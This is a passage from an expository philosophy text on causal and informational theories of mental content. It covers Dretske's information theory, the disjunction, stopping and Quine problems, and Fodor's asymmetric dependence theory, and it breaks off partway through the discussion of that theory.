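# The Disjunction and Stopping Problems for Causal Theories of Mental Content, and Whether Representation Needs Resemblance

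## Mental content and the causal theory of it

Thoughts, beliefs and perceptions are about things. A belief may be about tomorrow's weather, and a perception about a horse in a field. Philosophers call what such a state is about, or how it presents things as being, its *content*. Causal theories of mental content are attempts to explain where content comes from. They start from the idea that a state is about whatever causes it in the right way, so thoughts of horses are about horses because horses cause them. The modern versions date from the late 1970s and the 1980s, and several came out of the University of Wisconsin, where Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske worked. Schulte's *Mental Content* (2023) still counts causal and informational approaches among the main accounts of the subject.

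### Content and error

A mental state's content determines the conditions under which the state is accurate or true. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the belief that today is sunny. Whether this belief is true depends on both the weather and the belief's content. If it had been the belief that today is hot, the same weather might have made it false. A theory of content explains only what would have to be the case for the belief to be true, not whether it is the case.

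A mental state can have a content and still be false. If someone looks over a gate at night, sees a cow, and thinks that a horse is there, the thought is a *misrepresentation* because it represents something that is not so. Smoke, by contrast, means fire in the sense that, in ordinary conditions, there is no smoke without fire, and if there was no fire, the smoke never meant fire. Tree rings mean years of growth in the same way. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and as Egan points out in *How to Think about Mental Content*, mental states differ from smoke and tree rings exactly in that they can, and sometimes do, misrepresent.

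Any theory of content therefore has to allow for error. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober accept that a theory might imply that a few kinds of belief are never false. But they rule out any theory on which no belief could ever be false, since people get things wrong all the time.

A theory must also account for content without presupposing it, and this second requirement does more to explain why philosophers turned to causes. A red octagon at a junction means "stop" because people have agreed that it does. Thoughts cannot get all their content this way, because agreeing on something already takes thoughts with content. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, turned this into a condition on theories. He wanted a statement of the form "R represents S if and only if C", where C contains no words such as "means", "refers to" or "intends". Philosophers call a theory that meets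 this condition *naturalistic*. Such a theory would apply to more than people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, causal theorists assume that anyone who built a genuinely thinking computer would have to give some of its inner parts content by purely physical means.

### Three questions about the cow in the dark

"What is this state about?" is really several questions, and the cow in the dark gives each of them a different answer.

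- Which particular object is the perception of? That cow, the one behind the gate.
- Which properties does the perception attribute to the object? Perhaps being large, dark and four-legged, and having a certain outline.
- What does the general concept HORSE apply to? Horses, all of them, including the ones this person will never meet. (Capitals mark the name of a concept.)

In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) distinguishes seeing an object from recognising it as something. A person can see a duck without getting the information that it is a duck, for example when the light is dim and the duck is so far away that it is barely visible. Dretske, his small daughter and his dog can all see the same daisy. He sees it as a daisy, she sees it as a flower, and he does not guess how the dog sees it. On his account, a person sees the object they are getting information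 about, and what they recognise it as depends on which piece of that information they extract and use.

Which properties an experience attributes is a separate question from which object it is of, because an experience can be of the right object and still be wrong about it. Someone looking at a piano has an experience that presents it as having a certain shape, colour and texture. If the experience is illusory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* notes, the piano lacks some of the features the experience presents it as having.

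General concepts differ from representations of particular things. Fodor contrasts the concept *tiger*, which represents every tiger, with the concept *this tiger*, which represents only one. Causation also plays a different role in the two cases. Most philosophers agree that a person perceives a particular elephant only if that elephant is among the causes of the experience. But the concept ELEPHANT applies to elephants even when a quiz question prompted the thought and no elephant is nearby.

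A theory that treats what causes a thought as the same thing as what its concept applies to cannot account for this error. The thought that the cow is a horse is mistaken only because a cow caused it and the concept HORSE applies only to horses. If a concept applied to whatever caused its use, HORSE would apply to the cow, and the thought would be true.

### The simple causal rule

The plainest causal theory is a one-line rule:

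**State S means X if and only if Xs cause S.**

The rule concerns kinds of state, or *types*, and each occurrence of a type is a *token*. A person's concept HORSE is a type, and a token of it occurs each time the person thinks of something as a horse. In *Covariance II*, Cummins gives the version that Fodor called the crude causal theory, on which a token denotes the thing that caused it and a type expresses the property whose instances reliably cause its tokens. The claim about tokens bears on which particular object a state concerns, and the claim about types bears on what a general concept applies to. The rule extends naturally to the properties that a perception attributes if we apply it to parts of the perceptual state, so that some part represents brown because brown things cause that part to occur.

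A charitable reading of "reliably" is that horses tend to cause the state when the thinker meets them in decent conditions. If every horse had to cause the state, the rule would be false, because most horses never come near the thinker. On the charitable reading, though, the theorist has to say which conditions count as decent without using words like "means".

The causes of a belief also form a chain. When a person sees a dog, the dog reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, the retina sends signals along the optic nerve, and the brain enters a state that is the person's belief that a dog is there. Causes near the end of this chain, such as the pattern on the retina, are *proximal*. Causes further out, such as the dog, are *distal*. Ordinary perceptual beliefs are about distal things. Roche and Sober accept theories on which some beliefs are about retinal states, as some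 of an eye doctor's beliefs presumably are, but they reject any theory on which no belief is about the outside world.

A conscious state also has a *phenomenal character*, which is what it is like for the subject to be in it, such as how a brown horse looks in sunlight or how a trumpet sounds. Under the simple causal rule, content does not depend on phenomenal character, so two states with completely different phenomenal characters could have the same content, provided that the same things caused both.

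### Dretske's notion of information

Dretske gave the causal idea a more exact form by asking what an effect tells an observer about its cause. He started from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon developed to measure how *much* information passes from a source to a receiver. A throw of a fair die, for instance, reduces six equally likely outcomes to one, and so generates log₂ 6 bits of information, or about 2.6. But a number of bits does not distinguish the news that one's grandmother has had a stroke from the news that one's daughter is getting married. Dretske wanted to know *which* information a signal carries, and he defined it through conditional probability:

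**A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.**

Here s is some item at the source, F is a property it may have, and k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if, given the reading, the probability that there is fuel is 1. The second half of the definition excludes what the receiver's knowledge already guaranteed. Dretske illustrates the role of k with a chess example in which a signal indicates that your opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If you already know that pieces occupy all but one of the other squares it could have moved to, the signal also carries the information that the knight is on the remaining square, which it does not carry to someone without this knowledge.

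The probabilities have to reflect lawful dependence. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of the room it is in but not of the room next door, even if both happen to be at 72°F, because a change next door would not have changed the reading. So an effect carries information about its cause when, in the prevailing conditions, only that cause could have produced it.

The simple causal rule requires that horses produce the state, whereas Dretske's stricter definition runs in the other direction and requires that the state guarantee a horse. If both horses and cows in the dark produce a state, it meets the causal rule's requirement for horses but not Dretske's.

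Dretske requires a probability of exactly 1 for several reasons. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G without carrying the information that s is both. For example, it might make F and G each 0.91 probable, but the probability of both together would be only about 0.83 if the two are independent. Dretske also wants information to pass along chains, so that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, much as a photocopy of a photocopy preserves the original text. With a threshold below 1, small uncertainties at each link could add up until the information was lost. Information would also no longer be enough for knowledge, since someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not *know* that it is red.

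In *Probability and information*, Suppes thought Dretske's demand for a probability of 1 was a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan. The worry is that hardly anything in nature is that certain. The spring in a voltmeter, for example, could always weaken. Dretske replies that when we talk about information, we hold certain background conditions fixed, including the state of the spring, and compute the probabilities within those limits. He admits that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, and argues that the concept of knowledge contains the same element. He may well be right about knowledge, but the admission is awkward for a theory of content, because if people's interests settle which possibilities count, a naturalistic theory still has to explain those interests.

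Dretske gives two reasons why information in this sense is not yet content. First, a signal usually carries many pieces of information at once. The sound in the hall carries the information that the doorbell is ringing and that someone is pressing the button, but a belief that the bell is ringing need not be about the button. Second, information is never false, whereas a belief can be. If s is not F, no signal carries the information that s is F.

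Dretske explains belief in terms of information and function. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place, whether or not there is, because map-makers gave blue ink the function of carrying that information. Dretske proposes that neural structures acquire such functions through learning, and that a false belief is a token of a structure that is failing to perform its function.

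### The appeal of causes, and a test

Fodor knew of only two sorts of naturalistic theory of representation, those based on resemblance and those based on causation, and he thought the resemblance theories were certainly wrong. Dissatisfaction with "picture" theories, on which a representation is about whatever it looks like, helped start the causal programme. Stampe asked what makes a photograph a photograph of Judy rather than of her identical twin Trudy, who looks just the same. The natural answer was that Judy had played the right causal part in producing it.

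Causation seemed to be the relation that a theory of mental content needed. The sciences already use it, and Fodor remarks that to doubt whether causation belongs to the natural order is to doubt whether there is one. Causation also connects thought to the world. If the concept HORSE gets its content from its causal relation to horses, there is no further puzzle about how an idea in the head can be about animals outside it.

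Another attraction of Dretske's version was that information is somewhat fine-grained, as belief is. Suppose that every sphere in some region happens to be plastic. A neural state could depend on a thing's being spherical without depending in the same way on its being plastic. It would then carry the first piece of information without the second, much as a person can believe that a thing is a sphere without believing that it is plastic. Voltmeters and thermometers have this feature too, so the difference between instruments and minds looks like one of degree. Belief is still more fine-grained than information, however. If a law of nature tied being spherical to being plastic, no signal could carry one piece of information without the other, but a person could still believe that the thing was a sphere and have no view about whether it was plastic.

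Causal theories are best suited to thoughts about things we can perceive, such as horses, dogs and cows. Numbers and unicorns cause nothing, so thoughts about them need a different or additional treatment. Roche and Sober confine themselves to perceptual beliefs for now, and it is fair to judge a causal theory on its best cases.

Even there the simple causal rule gives too many answers, because different kinds of thing can cause the same state (the Disjunction Problem) and because every cause belongs to a chain of causes (the Stopping Problem). Fodor notes that a naturalistic condition, one that avoids all talk of meaning, could still leave more than one candidate for what a state represents. Roche and Sober treat a theory as having inputs and an output. The inputs are the candidate contents and the facts the theorist is entitled to use, which might be only facts about causes and probabilities,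 or might include evolutionary history, likeness or conscious experience. The output is a verdict on what the state is about. In clear cases people already know the right verdict, such as that HORSE applies to horses and not to cows in the dark or patterns on the retina. A theory of content must reach the single right verdict from the permitted facts alone, without relying on what everyone already knows the state to mean.

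## The Disjunction Problem and the Stopping Problem

Under the simple causal rule, a state means X if and only if Xs cause it. This rule gives the right answer for the concept HORSE if we consider only horses as causes. But many other things make people think of horses, and a horse itself causes the thought through a long series of intermediate causes.

### Deriving the Disjunction Problem

Suppose a woman walks home past a field of horses and cows. In daylight the horses cause her to think of something as a horse, and after dark the cows sometimes do too. The problem then follows in five steps.

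1. Horses cause tokens of her concept HORSE.
2. So, by the simple causal rule, HORSE means *horse*.
3. Cows on dark nights also cause tokens of HORSE.
4. So, by the same rule, HORSE means *cow on a dark night*.
5. The rule supports both answers equally, so either HORSE means *horse or cow on a dark night*, or it has no definite meaning.

The natural reply, that step 3 describes mistakes and mistakes should not count, is circular. Fodor calls such tokens "wild" because something other than what the state represents caused them. Identifying them therefore requires already knowing what the state represents, which the rule was supposed to establish.

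Fodor's own derivation uses correlation. Suppose two types of situation, S and T, are each sufficient but not necessary to cause a type of representation, R. On the causal theories he discusses, R represents the situation its tokens correlate with. Some tokens of R occur with S and others with T, so R correlates better with "S or T" than with either alone. On these theories, R therefore represents "S or T".

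Suppose that horses caused 90 of the woman's last 100 HORSE thoughts and that cows on dark nights caused the other 10. If we know only that she is having such a thought, the probability that a horse is there is 0.9, but the probability that a horse or a cow on a dark night is there is 1. Dretske's definition of information requires a probability of 1, so her thought carries only the disjunctive information. Changing the numbers would not help much, because a disjunction is true whenever either half is true and so can never be less probable than one of its halves. A theorist who looks for the content that best fits the state's causes will therefore tend to end up with a longer disjunction.

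The problem arises even if the woman has never made a mistake, because lawful connections also cover what *would* cause the state. According to Fodor, Dretske accepts this in a case about water. A planet has both H₂O and XYZ, an imaginary liquid with a different chemical make-up that people also call water. A learner acquires the concept WATER from samples of XYZ alone. Dretske concludes that when she believes something is water, she believes it is either H₂O or XYZ, because H₂O would have prompted the same concept if she had come across it. By the same reasoning, someone who has never been out after dark already has a HORSE concept that covers cows on dark nights, provided such a cow would fool her.

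Roche and Sober state the problem in terms of probability. Let X be the proposition that a horse is there, Y the proposition that a cow on a dark night is there, and B the proposition that the thinker is in the belief state in question. They assume that

**1 > P(X or Y) > P(X and Y) = 0, with P(B and X) > 0 and P(B and Y) > 0.**

In words, X and Y never hold together, it is possible but not certain that one of them holds, and each sometimes accompanies the belief. A theory can handle the Disjunction Problem if, in at least one such case, it implies that the belief's content is X, and not Y or "X or Y". This is a weak requirement, since a theory can meet it and still go wrong in many other cases. This formulation is also more general than Fodor's, which requires that X and Y each be sufficient for the belief.

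Step 5 left open whether the result is a disjunctive content or no definite content. Fodor illustrates the difference with an example about a coin rather than a thought. The diameter of a coin in his pocket depends on both the air temperature and his body temperature, and it varies with each when the other stays fixed. Fodor sees no grounds for saying that the diameter represents one and not the other. If it represented a combination of the two, it would match what it represents perfectly and could never misrepresent anything.

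### What a disjunctive content would cost

Accepting the disjunction gives the state a definite meaning, but it makes error impossible. When the woman looks at a cow in the dark and thinks that a horse is there, her thought is true, because a horse or a cow on a dark night *is* there. If a donkey in fog later fools her, then donkeys in fog belong in the disjunction as well, and that thought is true too. Anything that misleads her is one of the causes of the state, and so part of what the state means. Fodor connects this with a puzzle of Plato's about how false belief is possible.

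The disjunctive reading also gives her correct thoughts the wrong content. When she sees a horse at noon and thinks that a horse is there, her thought comes out true, but she would be thinking that the animal is a horse or a cow on a dark night or a donkey in fog, which is not what most people think when they look at a horse at noon.

In later work, Fodor also objects that disjunctive contents would undermine psychological laws. He thinks there ought to be psychological generalisations that apply to mental states because of their content. For example, people who want to ride and believe there is a horse in the next field tend to go there. If content is part of the natural world, such generalisations should be causal laws, like those of other sciences. But scientific laws are not usually about disjunctive properties. There are laws about copper and generalisations about sparrows, but none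 about things that are either copper or sparrows, because the members of that class have nothing relevant in common. The same is largely true of the class of horses, cows on dark nights and donkeys in fog.

The lists would presumably differ between people, too. A short-sighted visitor would have a longer list than a vet with good eyes, so the two would believe different things even when we would ordinarily say that both believe there is a horse in the next field. A law about either belief might then apply to very few people.

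This objection will not persuade philosophers who expect psychology to do without beliefs, among whom Fodor counts Stephen Stich and the Churchlands. But the point about error does not depend on any view about psychological laws, and is enough to rule out the disjunctive reading as a general account.

A theorist cannot simply forbid disjunctive contents, either, since some concepts have them. SIBLING, for example, correctly applies to both brothers and sisters. In a later formulation that Roche and Sober quote, Fodor says that a causal theory has to allow for two cases. Sometimes two kinds of thing cause a symbol because it means both, and sometimes because it means one and people mistake the other for it. The simple causal rule treats these cases alike, because brothers and sisters both cause SIBLING, just as horses and cows on dark nights both cause HORSE.

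### Causes that involve no mistake

The Disjunction Problem is broader than the problem of explaining false belief, because some unwanted causes involve no false belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of dogs, so the question has caused a token of DOG. Similarly, if someone asked the woman what used to pull stagecoaches, she would think of horses. She would not be mistaking the question for a horse or thinking anything false. But the question would cause a token of HORSE, so the simple causal rule would add it to the meaning, which would become *horse, or cow on a dark night, or question about stagecoaches*.

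The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* conclude that a theory can face the Disjunction Problem without facing a problem about false belief. A solution that explains false belief may therefore be incomplete. A theorist might have a good way to exclude causes that operate in bad light, and so explain mistaking a cow for a horse, but still be unable to explain why HORSE is not partly about questions.

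The encyclopedia also lists LSD, well-placed electrodes in the brain, a brain tumour, and random quantum fluctuations as causes of a concept's tokens. Nobody knows in advance which thoughts these might produce. In principle, any of them could make a person think of horses, even though HORSE is not about any of them.

Fodor calls this feature of meaning *robustness*. Lancaster University's *Fodor*, a set of notes on his later theory, explains it as the way a symbol means *cow* even though things other than cows may cause it. Robustness is useful because a person who could think of horses only while a horse stood in front of her could not plan a ride for tomorrow or remember the horse she had as a child. So a good theory of content should explain why the other causes make no difference to the meaning, rather than rule them out.

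### Deriving the Stopping Problem

Suppose now that it is noon, a cow is standing in plain view, and the woman correctly believes that a cow is there. The simple causal rule still gives too many answers, even though this case involves no odd questions or cows on dark nights.

Some of the sunlight striking the cow reflects into the viewer's eyes and forms a pattern on each retina, where cells begin to fire. Signals pass along the optic nerve to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station deep in the brain, and then to the visual cortex. Further brain activity leads to her belief. The causal chain also extends back from the cow to its parents, their parents, earlier species of cattle, and eventually the Big Bang.

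We can apply the rule at any point in this chain:

- Cows cause the belief, so it means that there is a cow.
- Light reflected from cows causes it, so it means that there is light of that kind.
- Cow-shaped patterns on the retina cause it, so it means that there is such a pattern.
- Certain patterns of activity in the visual cortex cause it, so it means that they are occurring.
- Parents of cows cause it, so it means that there was a parent of a cow.

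The Big Bang is perhaps easy to dismiss, because it is among the causes of every thought and so cannot distinguish thoughts about cows from thoughts about horses. The cow's parents are harder to dismiss this way, since the parents of cows are not among the causes of horse sightings. The theorist needs a reason to exclude them that doesn't assume what the belief is about, even though it may seem silly to suppose that it is about them.

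In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson raises the problem for causes nearer to the representation than the object itself. If a mental representation is about whatever reliably causes it, why doesn't a representation of a cow mean that there is a cow-shaped impression on the retina, instead of or as well as meaning that there is a cow? The same question arises for other senses. When someone hears a dog, the possible contents listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include the sound, the vibration of the eardrum, and the motion of the stapes, a small bone in the middle ear.

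As before, we could accept a disjunction and say the belief means that there is a cow, a cow-shaped retinal pattern, or a parent of a cow. This would again make errors disappear. If a good plaster model fooled the woman, it would do so by producing a cow-shaped pattern on her retina, and that pattern would make her belief true.

Roche and Sober give a probabilistic statement of this problem too. They write the chain as

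**C_d → X → C_p → B.**

Here X is the proposition that a cow is there, C_d describes some more distal cause, C_p describes a more proximal one such as the retinal pattern, and B says that the thinker has the belief. Each cause in the chain raises the probability of everything that comes after it. In addition, each link *screens off* the earlier links from the later ones. For the retinal pattern, this means that

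**P(B | C_p and X) = P(B | C_p),**

and that the corresponding equation holds when the pattern is absent. Once we know whether the retinal pattern occurred, learning whether there was a cow does not change the probability of the belief. The belief is just as likely if a model produced the pattern. A theory can handle the Stopping Problem if there is at least one case of this kind in which the theory implies that the content is X and not C_p or C_d.

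Screening off helps to explain why the near end of the causal chain is hard to exclude. The cow affects the belief only by affecting the retina, so the state of the retina predicts the belief at least as well as the cow's presence does. A theory must also do more than allow beliefs about things outside the *mind*. Roche and Sober, who assume here that minds are inside bodies, call that weaker demand the solipsism problem. A theory on which every belief was about the thinker's retina might meet it, but then nobody would have beliefs about cows.

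### Information that passes along the chain

Galen Strawson argues in *Real Intentionality v.2* that Dretske's notion of information leads back to the problem, even though it requires more than causation. Let A, B, C, D and E be successive events in a chain, with E the mental state at the end.

1. E carries information about D. Someone who knew enough about E could know that D had happened, because only D could have brought E about.
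2. In the same way, D carries information about C, C about B, and B about A.
3. So E carries information about D, C, B and A, and about anything beyond A to which the same reasoning applies.

If a state is about whatever it carries information about, then E is about the cow and every link between the cow and E. The argument relies on Dretske's view that information passes along a chain undiminished. If the information about the cow reaches the brain intact, so does the information about the links in between.

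Strawson thinks this is one of two ways in which a causal or informational theory allows too much aboutness. The other is that nearly everything would be about something. The flight of a football carries information about the kick that caused it, and every photon carries information about its source. He thinks a photograph or a reflection in a puddle may seem like a special case because we are familiar with vision. "If any photo has it," he writes of aboutness without experience, "so does any photon." A theorist who accepts that conclusion, or finds a further condition that excludes footballs and photons, must still explain why a thought of a cow is not also a thought of light.

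The transitivity argument is valid, since if E guarantees D and D guarantees C, then E guarantees C. But it applies to a real thought only if each link guarantees the one before it. If a plaster model could have produced the same retinal pattern, the pattern does not guarantee a cow, and no information about the cow enters the optic nerve. And if the cow produces one retinal pattern when it is near and another when it is far away, and both lead to the same belief, then the belief does not guarantee either pattern. In this second case the belief might still guarantee the cow, which seems to help the causal theorist. But the belief would also guarantee that *one or another* of the patterns had occurred, so there would still be a disjunctive candidate content close to the brain.

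The problem is worse for the simple causal rule, because that rule does not require a guarantee. The retinal patterns and the cow both cause the belief, so under this rule the belief represents both.

### Lucy, Louis and Mandy

In Strawson's main example, Lucy is thinking about, or perhaps visualising, an absent moose called Mandy. Her experience has ordinary causal links to Mandy, because she has seen her, seen pictures of her, or read about her. Louis is having an experience with exactly the same phenomenal character, and he is disposed to behave and think just as Lucy is. But he has never had any contact with a moose, and a freak brainstorm caused his whole condition.

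Strawson holds that Lucy's thought is about Mandy. Louis's thought is not about Mandy or any other real object, although he believes it is. The only relevant difference between them is what caused their experiences. This half of the example supports the causal theorist, since causation seems to play some part in determining what a thought is about.

But Lucy's thought has many causes besides Mandy. Light travelled from Mandy, or from a page, to Lucy's eyes. Electrical activity followed in her optic nerve, and other events in her brain led directly to the thought. Her thought is not about any of these, and Strawson asks how it "knows" where to stop on the way back through these causes. As a test, he invites the reader to think of an absent friend. It seems plain that the thought is about the friend, not the nerve activity that came before it.

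He makes the same point about a glass on a table. A person who looks at the glass can think about it alone, and not about the pattern on her retina, the light a metre in front of her eyes, or what her brain was doing just before the thought occurred.

The case also exposes a gap in the argument from photographs that helped to make causal theories attractive. Judy's part in producing a photograph explains why it is of her and not her twin Trudy, but not why it is of her rather than the light that travelled from her face to the camera, which also helped to produce it. Perhaps human habits settle what photographs and sound recordings are of, because people are interested in faces and voices and usually not in light waves. Strawson leaves this possibility open, but he does not think it could be true of Lucy's thought, which he says is about Mandy as a matter of objective fact, whatever anyone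 finds it useful to say.

A philosopher could avoid the problem by rejecting this claim. On Strawson's reading, Daniel Dennett thinks that nothing is really about anything, and that talking as if it were is just a useful way to explain and predict behaviour. Someone who held this view would not need to find the fact that makes Lucy's thought a thought about Mandy. But causal theorists cannot take this view, because they accept that thoughts have content and want to explain how. Strawson's own answer relies on Lucy's conscious sense of what she is thinking about.

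### Quine's Problem

Both problems so far involve causes that can, at least in principle, occur separately. A cow can be in a dark field without a horse, and a retinal pattern can occur without a cow. W. V. Quine raised a harder case in 1960, when writing about how to translate a completely unknown language. Suppose its speakers use a certain word when rabbits are present. The word may mean *rabbit*, but wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as ears and legs still joined to the animal, and a rabbit stage, which is a short stretch of a rabbit's life. How could a translator find out that the word means *rabbit* and not one of these?

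The same question arises for the concept RABBIT. Whenever a rabbit causes a token of it, undetached rabbit parts and a rabbit stage are also present. We can't remove the rabbit and leave its undetached parts in place to see whether the thought still occurs. So if a law connects rabbits with the concept, another law connects undetached rabbit parts with it. Dretske's notion of information can separate being spherical from being plastic when the two go together by chance, but it can't separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because those don't go together by chance.

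The contents "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" seem to differ. If there is one rabbit on the lawn, it is true that there is exactly one rabbit there, but false that there is exactly one undetached rabbit part there. Someone can think the first without thinking the second.

Here too, a theorist could accept that the thought has no definite content, or that its content is the disjunction *rabbit or undetached rabbit parts or rabbit stage*. Unlike *horse or cow on a dark night*, this disjunction would allow for error. A person who took a hare for a rabbit would still be wrong, because a hare is not a rabbit and has no rabbit parts or rabbit stages. So Quine's Problem is not mainly about false belief, since a theory could correctly distinguish true thoughts from false ones in every encounter with an animal without determining which of these contents they have.

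### Rival names

The literature uses several names for these problems, and some of them overlap.

The name "disjunction problem" comes from Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, although Roche and Sober point out that Dretske had discussed the essence of the problem a year earlier. *Covariance II* distinguishes it from the converse problem that not all cats cause tokens of CAT. In *Double Disjunctivitis*, Mariano divides the disjunction problem in two. The one Fodor made famous, which Mariano calls the Represented-Disjunction Problem, arises when several properties have lawful connections to one symbol. The other arises when one property has lawful connections to several symbols, as when a horse prompts both HORSE and ANIMAL.

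Strawson writes of "the stopping problem" in *Real Intentionality v.2* (2005), though others credit the name to a 2008 version of the paper. Roche and Sober, who call it the distality problem, trace the problem back at least to David Armstrong in 1968 and to Dretske in 1981. It is also called the "horizontal disjunction problem", which makes sense if we draw the causal chain as a line across the page.

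Garson contrasts this horizontal problem with a "vertical" one. Certain cells in a toad's brain respond to worms. Even if we agree that their activity is about the worm and not about the toad's retina, we can still ask whether it represents the worm as a worm, as something edible, or as a small elongated object moving in a certain way. This resembles Quine's Problem in that the worm has all of these properties at once. It differs in that an object can have some of these properties without the others, since a strip of cardboard can be small, elongated and moving without being edible.

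Philosophers sometimes disagree about which problem a case belongs to. Schulte imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that catch the red ones because they need the potassium. The toad's brain state could represent either the redness or the potassium. Because the potassium causes the redness, and so lies further back in the causal chain, Schulte treats the case as a "far-out" version of the distality problem, a label that Garson takes from Price. Garson thinks it is another case of the vertical problem, because both properties belong to the same insect and the only question is which of them the toad represents.

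### Why a cure for one problem may not cure another

The Disjunction Problem, the Stopping Problem and Quine's Problem all arise because a state has more causes than it has contents. They differ in where the extra causes are. The Disjunction Problem involves *causal spread*, in which different kinds of thing cause the state on different occasions. The Stopping Problem involves *causal depth*, in which the extra causes lie along a single chain on a single occasion. Quine's Problem involves *causal superimposition*, in which the rival candidates are present at the same place and time, and none can be present without the others.

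Roche and Sober distinguish the first two problems in a similar way. They call the Disjunction Problem synchronic because *horse* and *horse or cow on a dark night* are rival descriptions of how things are at one time. The first entails the second, but neither causes the other. The Stopping Problem is diachronic because its candidates are usually events at different times, with earlier ones causing later ones.

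Three simple remedies show why this matters. Each removes some of the unwanted causes, though none is a serious theory of content.

| Remedy | Disjunction Problem: horse, or cow on a dark night? | Stopping Problem: cow, retinal pattern, or cow's parent? | Quine's Problem: rabbit, or undetached rabbit parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only causes that operate in good light | Removes the cow on a dark night | Removes neither rival | Does not remove the parts |
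| Count only causes outside the thinker's body | Does not remove the cow on a dark night | Removes the retinal pattern but not the parent | Does not remove the parts |
| Count only whole animals | Does not remove the cow on a dark night | Removes the retinal pattern but not the parent | Removes the parts |

Good light stops the woman from mistaking cows for horses, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, normal viewing conditions do not exclude intermediate causes, such as the stimulation of her retina. Restricting the candidate contents to whole animals rules out Quine's rabbit parts, but it does not rule out a cow on a dark night, which is also a whole animal.

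The problems a theorist has to solve also depend on which question about content is at issue. If we ask only which particular object a perception is of, the Disjunction Problem does not arise. The perception in the dark field is of the cow, because a perception is of a horse only if a horse is among its causes, and no horse was. Quine's Problem seems not to matter here either, because there is little point in asking whether someone saw the rabbit or a collection of its undetached parts. But the Stopping Problem remains, since light and retinal activity are among the causes of every visual perception. A theory of what general concepts apply to has to deal with all three problems.

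Solving one problem can even make another worse. Suppose that a horse in daylight and a cow in the dark produce retinal patterns that are alike in the respects that prompt the thought of a horse. We could then get rid of the disjunction by saying that HORSE means *retinal pattern of that sort*, a single content that covers both occasions. But this gives the wrong answer to the Stopping Problem, and the woman would no longer be mistaken about the cow. If we insist instead that the content is something out in the field, we have to choose again between horses and cows on dark nights, because both can produce the pattern.

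The near end of the causal chain can also produce disjunctions. Horses at different distances cast retinal images of different sizes, so no single retinal pattern accompanies every sighting of a horse. This seems to favour the horse as the content, but Garson notes that someone could still propose that the state represents a long disjunction of retinal patterns. A theorist who wants the content to be the horse then needs a reason to reject that proposal too.

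For this reason, Roche and Sober test theories against the two problems together as well as separately. They call solving both at once the "hard problem", and none of the purely probabilistic theories they examine can do it.

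## Solutions that use only causes, laws and probabilities

The simple causal rule counts every cause of a state. An obvious repair is to count only some causes, picked out by facts about causes, laws and probabilities. Stampe made an early attempt, counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions. In good light, the woman who walks home past the field mistakes nothing else for a horse, so this restriction excludes the cows she sees on dark nights.

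Fodor raised two difficulties for the idea that a mental state means whatever causes it in good conditions (see the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). First, if only horses in good light count, HORSE might mean *horse in good light*. Second, even if HORSE does mean *horse* in good light, both horses and cows cause it in the dark, so one could equally say that it means *horse or cow* there. The theorist needs a reason to let the good conditions settle what the state means in the bad ones.

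### A period of learning

Dretske proposed that a state gets its content while a person is learning the concept. Suppose a teacher shows the woman horses in daylight, along with cows, donkeys and plaster models, and corrects her until only horses produce the state. During the lessons, the probability that a horse is there, given the state, is 1. The state therefore carries the information that a horse is there, and it acquires the function of carrying that information. When a cow in the dark later produces the state, her thought is false, because the state already means that a horse is there.

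This proposal also rules out the content *horse or cow on a dark night*, which has a probability of 1 during the lessons too. In Roche and Sober's summary, Dretske requires, roughly, that a state's content be logically stronger than anything else the state carries as information. "That is a horse" entails "that is a horse or a cow on a dark night", but not vice versa, so the content is *horse*.

Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning. Children use a word rightly and wrongly for a long time before they settle on a usage, and adults go on adjusting theirs. His more damaging objection is that if the woman had met a cow in the dark on the last evening of her training, the cow would have produced the state. Dretske counts such possibilities in the case of H₂O and XYZ, so by his own standard she learned a concept that covers cows on dark nights. The theorist can't appeal to the teacher's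 intention that she learn about horses, because that intention has content too.

Lessons don't rule out retinal patterns as what the state represents. If the state guaranteed that a horse was present, it also guaranteed that one of the usual patterns had occurred. The requirement of logical strength doesn't help either, because neither "that is a horse" nor "such a pattern is on my retina" entails the other. Their conjunction is stronger than both, so this rough statement of the theory implies that she is thinking about a horse and her retina together.

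### Dependence between laws

In 1987 Fodor published a different proposal, which he refined in 1990. Cows on dark nights make the woman think HORSE only because horses do. If horses lost their power to make her think HORSE, cows in the dark would lose it too. But if a good torch stopped her from mistaking cows for horses, horses would still make her think HORSE. Fodor called this one-way relation *asymmetric dependence*. On his theory, HORSE means *horse* if it meets three conditions.

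1. It is a law that horses cause HORSE.
2. If anything else causes HORSE, its power to do so depends on the law about horses, and the law about horses doesn't depend on it.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the law about horses would immediately break the others.

The third condition excludes dependence that is merely historical. For example, a bell makes Pavlov's dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean food.

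The theory gives the right verdict on both the cow in the dark and the disjunction. Horses-or-cows cause HORSE only because horses do, whereas horses could still cause it if cows did not. Unlike appeals to good light or a careful teacher, the theory also accounts for robustness, because it covers causes that involve no mistake. For example, a question about stagecoaches makes the woman think of horses only because HORSE is already connected to horses.

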